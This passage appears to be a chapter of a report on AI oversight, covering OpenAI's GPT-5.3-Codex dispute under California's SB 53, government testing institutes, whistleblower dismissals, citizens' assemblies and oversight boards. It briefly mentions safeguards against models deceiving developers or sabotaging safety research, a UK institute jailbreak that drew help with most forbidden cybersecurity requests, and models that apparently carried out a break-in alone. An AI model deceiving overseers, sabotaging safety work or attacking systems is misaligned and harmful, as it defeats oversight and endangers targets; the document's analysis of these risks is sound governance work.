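A dispute of this kind arose a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that SB 53 now obliges it to follow. A model with this rating could, for example, carry out a whole cyberattack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target.

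The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

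OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework required those safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The company added that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its internal experts agreed.

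| What is known about a model rated High | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| It lacks long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Nobody can measure its autonomy well | Safeguards required | Depends on the company's judgment |

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. OpenAI wrote that it had neither robust tests nor a settled threshold for long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of models used inside the company was not yet good enough for the formal safeguards report that its framework would call for. Whether OpenAI had kept its promise therefore depended on how one read the framework. On OpenAI's reading, it also depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well.

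OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model was capable enough. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, even its own reading would probably have required the safeguards. OpenAI had some evidence for its view, and a company that assumed every untested danger was real could release very little. But choosing which mistake to guard against is the kind of value judgment Douglas described, and OpenAI presented the result as a technical finding.

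The critics disputed that finding as well. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

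California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has ruled on the complaint. A judge could have settled much of it without training in computer science, because the main question was what a written promise meant. The Midas Project could not take that question to court itself. It could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the note about its wording.

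After the Hugging Face break-in that July, the argument turned to whether the models involved had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" they had, since they had worked alone over a weekend and tried one line of attack after another. The break-in shows how soon OpenAI needed a reliable test of autonomy. Because it involved newer models, it does not show that the company was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

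### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States each have a public body whose own specialists test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, belongs to the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Companies often give both bodies access to models before release, under voluntary agreements.

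CAISI and the UK institute both tested GPT-5.3-Codex early. CAISI ran its own cybersecurity tests and used the model to look for unknown flaws in software, which it planned to report to the developers. The UK institute tried to get past the model's safeguards. In about ten hours, it wrote a single message that got the model to help with 77.8 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

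The number of attempts matters a great deal here. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, a success rate of only 0.75 per cent per attempt would be enough, since

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 0.78.

A determined attacker can automate 200 attempts, but each one gives a company that monitors its users a chance to notice. OpenAI published the institute's result and released the model, arguing that such methods were hard to discover and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them.

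The UK institute publishes research, some of its test results and free testing software. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, among other work. Both have specialists, but neither can force a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, had legal power over TEPCO but too few specialists to use it well. Companies may cooperate more with the institutes because the institutes have less power over them, but a company can refuse access just when a model is most worrying.

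In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up federal checks of the most advanced models for national security risks, which can last up to a month before release. Developers may choose whether to take part, as Newsday reported, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The framework for these checks was confidential. That September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released a letter in which a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish the framework. Keeping particular tests secret can stop developers from preparing for them, as Barr argued about bank stress tests, but secrecy about the rules of the process is harder to justify.

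A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in law with a budget of $100 million a year and adopt disclosure rules similar to California's and New York's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A secure budget would help CAISI keep its specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire.

### An industry body modelled on finance

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models. Rubio-Licht reported that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before release.

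FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation, funded by its members, that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Hassabis wanted testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". An industry body could pay enough to recruit people who understand the newest models, and could change its tests faster than Congress can change a law. It could also give all companies the same test, so that none could choose a lenient evaluator.

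Regulatory capture is the obvious danger, since companies would pay for the body that judged them and supply most of its experts. They might also agree on standards that suited large firms and kept out new ones, which was Kimura's worry about regulation. FINRA has two protections against this that a voluntary AI body would lack. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an AI company that failed a test could leave a voluntary body. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

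Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wanted agreed measurement standards, a way to tell the right people when a model fails a check, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, recommends that companies not appoint the people who oversee them and that they be bound by those people's decisions. The Oversight Board reviews what Meta removes from its social networks. Meta chose many of the board's first members and still funds it entirely, but must obey its rulings on individual cases and has restored posts as a result. A ruling that delayed a valuable AI model would cost a company far more than restoring a post.

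Elon Musk suggested that leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a good reason to look for them, much like the traders who disputed JPMorgan's valuations. But it also has a reason to exaggerate the faults, and it would learn a competitor's secrets.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may notice problems that a company leaves out of its documents. SB 53 legally protects some AI workers who report these problems, a protection that Bolsin lacked at Bristol.

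The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let them report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in a report. Late changes removed contractors from this protection.

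Suppose a company dismisses a researcher a month after she tells the attorney general that it skipped a required assessment. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up.

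The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, so New York employees depend on the state's general whistleblower law. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The White House accord's four layers include no protection for employees.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days after its president signed the accord. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three denied it and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) gives more of their accounts.

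- Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in.
- Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which a company IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and present the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot police themselves. They complain that OpenAI repeated its accusation without further evidence. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including the privacy of the people involved and the secrets it says they shared. Both sides could also be partly right, because a researcher whose job is to talk to evaluators can still break a rule about what to send them. Outsiders cannot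 tell from the two sides' statements whether that happened.

A lawsuit could make OpenAI produce its evidence, but SB 53 might not help the three researchers much. The law lists the people to whom an employee may safely report a danger, and outside evaluators are not on the list. An employee may therefore have less protection when reporting a concern to an evaluator, even one the company invited in, than when reporting it to the attorney general. California could add evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

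## Lay people as judges of technical questions

Officials, auditors and company boards examine AI companies' safety decisions under the new laws and agreements, while the public can at most read about those decisions. People without scientific training have sometimes known things that scientists missed, yet the usual reason for leaving the public out is that ordinary people do not know enough to judge. In 2025 and 2026, organisers in Switzerland and the United States asked randomly chosen residents to work on AI policy.

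### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. On 20 June the government stopped farmers in the affected area from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks because they assumed, based on clay soils, that the caesium would wash off the grass and bind to the soil. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays available to plant roots, so new grass took it up and the sheep ate it again. In late July ministers extended the ban indefinitely. The restricted area shrank over the years, but the last British restrictions did not end until June 2012.

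The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the dispute in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996). The farmers had not noticed the mistake about soil chemistry, but they knew hill farming. When officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the less contaminated valley grass, the farmers knew there was too little of it and that they would need it later in the year. An adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no sheep would eat. Scientists also tested whether a clay called bentonite would bind the caesium, by comparing sheep kept in fenced plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open hill would do badly in a pen, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

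Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium was older and came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists could check this because fallout contains two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in about two years and caesium-137 in about thirty, so almost no caesium-134 from 1957 was left by 1986. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134. If a sample from 1986 had four times as much, about half of its caesium-137 must have been older. Officials at first told farmers that the contamination came from Chernobyl, but by Wynne's account scientists later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

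### AIDS activists and drug trials

American AIDS activists of the 1980s had less relevant knowledge at first and set out to acquire more. The sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and statistics, read trial plans and went to scientific conferences. They also knew what patients in the trials were doing, which the researchers did not.

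Researchers preferred "clean" trials, in which patients took no other medicines and some received a placebo (a dummy pill). But dying patients did not want a placebo. Some had their pills chemically analysed, and some shared the real drug with others in the trial. Activists argued that trials patients found unacceptable were cruel and would also produce bad data.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A drug cuts deaths from 20 to 10 per cent, but 30 per cent of the placebo group secretly take it. Deaths in that group will then be

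0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 per cent.

The drug now seems to prevent 7 deaths per 100 patients instead of 10, and researchers would need almost twice as many patients to detect the difference reliably.

Some government statisticians already favoured looser rules, and the activists sided with them. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients to trials and let them take other medicines. Activists gained seats on the committees that planned government trials, and regulators agreed to let some patients have experimental drugs outside the trials.

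The activists sometimes disagreed about the evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked regulators to require a larger trial of a new drug before approving it, while other activists wanted faster access. The activists who had learned the most science had become specialists themselves, and Epstein noted that this distanced them from other patients.

### Experts without credentials

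In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to calling any of this lay expertise. The farmers were experts on hill sheep without formal credentials, and the activists became experts by studying. Neither case shows that a randomly chosen member of the public can judge a technical question. Collins and Evans wanted technical decisions to include everyone with relevant experience, credentialed or not, and to exclude people with none. Everyone could still take part in the political decision about what to do.

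Wynne replied in 2003 that somebody must first decide what the technical question is. Officials in Cumbria had asked how fast caesium would leave the sheep, while farmers also wanted to know how they would stay in business and whether Sellafield had caused earlier contamination. People with no technical knowledge may reasonably want a say in which of these questions scientists work on.

A randomly selected lay panel resembles the public, which is a good reason to let it judge questions of value, but it will usually miss the few people with unusual and relevant experience. If one resident in 200 is a hill farmer, for example, a random panel of 30 people will include no hill farmer about 86 per cent of the time (0.995^30). The panel therefore has to call people with such experience as witnesses.

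### Two designs for a science court

In his 1967 paper *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a formal way to settle technical disputes. The idea became known as the science court, and a presidential advisory group that he led worked out a procedure for it in 1976.

1. Expert advocates on each side list the factual claims they consider important.
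2. Each side accepts or disputes the other's claims, and a referee helps them narrow the differences.
3. The advocates argue the remaining points before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the result, and cross-examine each other.
4. The panel publishes its findings on the facts, without recommending a policy. Politicians then decide what to do.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revised the design in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), keeping the opposing experts but replacing the scientist judges with a jury of citizens.

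| | Kantrowitz | Pamuk |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Experts on opposing sides | Experts on opposing sides |
| Who judges | Scientists from neighbouring fields | Citizens |
| What they judge | Disputed facts | A policy question that depends on disputed science |
| Who weighs the values | Politicians, afterwards | The citizens, together with the evidence |

Pamuk's reason for the change is that facts and values do not separate as neatly as Kantrowitz hoped. If a science court had been asked how many rats had liver cancer in the dioxin study that Douglas examined, it would have faced the same doubtful slides as the seven pathologists who voted four to three. Its judges would have had to decide whether to risk a false alarm or a missed danger, and then present the result as a fact. Kantrowitz could answer that honest judges would report the disagreement. But a politician told of a four to three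 vote would still have to decide how cautious to be, and might not know that this is a value judgment.

No government has run Kantrowitz's full procedure. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who feared that a high-voltage power line would damage their health. The farmers also wanted to dispute whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court did not meet. In the 1980s Kantrowitz and the political scientist Roger Masters tried a smaller version at Dartmouth College on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Opposing scientists agreed on some joint statements about the technology. The procedure therefore seems better for finding where experts agree than for settling a dispute that is only partly technical.

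Denmark has tried something closer to Pamuk's version. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, held conferences at which a panel of about 15 citizens heard from experts and wrote a report. After the first conference, on genetic engineering, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a new biotechnology programme. But the citizens questioned the experts themselves instead of watching opposing advocates cross-examine each other.

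A citizen jury faces the difficulty Goldman described, that a novice cannot easily tell which expert is right. Cross-examination helps when one witness cannot answer, as it did in the hearings on reactor cooling. A jury could have followed METR's objection to the missing answer in Anthropic's survey, but would have had much more trouble choosing among the statistical assumptions behind the estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress. In a sensible compromise, specialists would first write down what they agree on and why they differ on the rest, and citizens would then decide what to do about the uncertainty.

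### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly at random, who hear from experts, discuss a subject for several days and make recommendations. Two recent assemblies dealt with AI.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| When | November 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Letters sent | 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Participants | 40 | 29 |
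| Time | Four days | Three weekends, about 40 hours |
| Main organiser | A university's AI centre | A nonprofit that promotes civic participation |
| Recommendations | 20 | 35 |

In Switzerland, 734 people answered the invitation letter and 177 of them were willing to attend, about 2.5 per cent of those invited. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of all who replied. The organisers used a weighted draw to correct for this, and 37.5 per cent of the final group had a degree. A weighted draw can balance education, age and politics, but it cannot make the group representative of people unwilling to spend two weekends discussing AI.

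The Swiss participants called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers, and a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses. The proposals are not binding, and the organisers described them as a basis for further discussion by universities and politicians.

The Snohomish assembly had a narrower subject and a clearer audience. It advised the county council on how the county government should use AI, after journalists revealed that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to write emails and draft policy. Each participant received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. The council promised in advance to respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, an editorial in the local newspaper HeraldNet, said the council was expected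 to explain which proposals it would carry out and which it would not.

A proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass. The 35 that passed included telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system, having humans make all final decisions, and setting up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that a proposal for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79 per cent. If all 29 people voted, that proposal failed by one vote.

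The participants also debated when the county should stop using an AI system. One group proposed a limit of 15 per cent errors in an audit, while others preferred 5 per cent. People can take part in that debate without a computer science degree, because the answer depends on how bad the errors are. A limit of 5 per cent might be stricter than necessary for a tool that drafts routine letters, but dangerously loose for the one that helps the county's emergency operators decide what to ask callers. The proposed oversight board would sort systems by risk, so it could set a different limit for each.

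Al Hleileh, a company founder who spoke to the assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that the residents asked what would happen to their data if a supplier were sold, and who would be accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. He thought they could ask these questions, rather than the usual ones about suppliers and purchasing, because they had no budget or business relationship to protect.

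The Snohomish County Council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but no county decision is publicly known to have changed so far. Neither assembly judged whether a particular AI model was safe, so the assemblies are better evidence that citizens can set rules for using AI than that citizens can review an AI company's safety argument.

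### How organisers can steer an assembly

Whoever chooses an assembly's subject and speakers can influence its conclusions. The Swiss assembly took place at the EPFL AI Center. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, also helped pay for the assembly. One of the centre's professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture and was a main speaker on the second day. The participants then recommended stable public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. In a survey at the end, they reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before.

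This does not prove that the centre steered them. In the earlier postal survey, 57 per cent of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. People may also come to like a technology more once they understand it. A separate association ran the discussions, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But that rating is weak evidence, because people cannot easily notice that a speaker was not invited.

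Jessica Rhodes, a primary school worker who took part in the Snohomish County assembly, complained that the facilitators kept cutting off discussion of AI's environmental effects. The organisers replied that they had to keep to what the county controlled directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators put them in an appendix. Several participants also wanted to question the county staff who used the AI tools. The county's executive had kept staff away, saying that this protected the assembly's independence, so the residents wrote rules for staff they had not heard from.

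A better test of steering would put the same question to several assemblies with different speakers and compare their answers. Researchers in England ran a partial version of this test in 2019, when they asked two juries of 18 people whether an AI system should prioritise accuracy or explanations of its decisions. Jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions but gave explanations at least equal weight in areas such as recruitment. However, the two juries had the same design, so any bias in how the organisers presented the choice could have affected both.

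Organisers could also let opposing groups each choose some of the speakers, and let participants call others after the first weekend. Kantrowitz's expert advocates would serve the same purpose, because each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An AI company can also set up an outside body to judge its decisions, as Anthropic did with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's legal documents provide for five voting trustees, who must serve the company's public purpose instead of a set of beneficiaries. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions.

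The Trust is less of a lay body than a citizens' assembly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety and national security among the trustees' fields. Other trustees have come from outside AI safety, such as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January. The trustees have also appointed directors from other industries, including the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

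The Next Web noted that the Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review when Anthropic published its risk report in August 2026. A trustee did not need to understand AI to see reasons for a review, since Anthropic had become less sure that it was below its threshold for automated research and had redefined that threshold five weeks earlier. The trustees may have thought another review unnecessary because METR was already examining parts of the report, but the Trust has not explained its decision.

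In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, called the Trust "genuinely innovative" and noted that directors it had appointed now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. They objected that its governing agreement is not public and that its trustees serve terms of only one year. Trustees who must be reappointed every year are less free to dissent.

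A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* emphasised. The lawyers who described the arrangement in 2023 called it a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions and a safeguard for shareholders' interests. Some protection of that kind is reasonable, since the trustees answer to no voters. But shareholders would also lose the most money if the Trust's directors delayed a model.

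### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, whose members include law professors and a former prime minister of Denmark, has a longer record. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 binding decisions on particular posts and more than 300 policy recommendations, which Meta may reject. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is the board's own count, and it counts minor and major changes equally.

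The board has less influence over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the company for announcing its new policies hastily, but could not reverse them. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* summarises an Engadget report that Meta's investment in the board has since dwindled.

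Suzanne Nossel, another member, has applied the board's experience to AI. The title of her *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta similarly agreed to obey the board's binding decisions before it knew which ones it would dislike. In an earlier essay, *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel described the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave as a constitution "about vibes, not rights". According to Yoshino and Lemos, she objects that there is no way to enforce the document and that it does not recognise users' rights.

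They recommend that AI companies set up bodies with:

- funding that the company cannot withdraw;
- members with fixed terms, whom the company can remove only for good cause;
- outside standards to judge by, such as human rights law;
- published decisions and reasons, with a public reply from the company.

These conditions would correct most of the faults the authors find in the Trust. The authors have an interest in the matter, since the Oversight Board has wanted to work with other companies and Meta has so far declined to pursue the idea. Judging an AI model also differs from judging a post. A board with no technical training can read a disputed post and form its own opinion, and Meta can restore the post weeks later. But a board judging an AI model would depend on specialists to tell it what the model can do, and a decision that comes weeks after release may be too late.

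### Questions for lay bodies and questions for specialists

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four jobs that people might give an assembly. An assembly is well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk to accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. It is badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. It also cannot manage an emergency, though it can decide in advance what officials may do in one.

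Applied to an AI company's safety decision, this gives roughly the following division.

| Question | Who should judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the model to help someone make a weapon? | Specialists | The answer depends on tests that few people can interpret, and some details are dangerous to share |
| What chance of that is acceptable? | A lay body | It is a value judgment, and the public bears the risk |
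| Who would be harmed, and who would benefit? | A lay body, with evidence from specialists and those affected | Specialists can estimate the effects but have no special authority to say what is fair |
| Did the company give reasons and answer objections? | A lay body | A careful reader can see an unanswered question |
| Are the answers technically correct? | Specialists, preferably on opposing sides | A fluent wrong answer can convince a novice |

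The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) concedes that nobody can completely separate technical decisions from political ones. It recommends giving assemblies mainly political questions and time to learn the technical background. Specialists will still make some value judgments while running their tests, such as how to classify a doubtful result. If they write these down, a lay body can ask how the conclusion would change if they had been more cautious. The lay members of Britain's medical regulator can ask the same question when doctors advise them about a colleague's conduct.

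*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to its pace, but rivals have little reason to trust evaluators whom the company engaged and who judge it by its own thresholds.

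How fast AI should advance is partly a value judgment about who should bear which risks, so citizens have a good claim to decide it. But a citizens' assembly has no power to make the US or Chinese government comply. It would also need specialists to estimate how dangerous each pace would be, and to express those estimates as probabilities citizens can compare instead of words such as "low".
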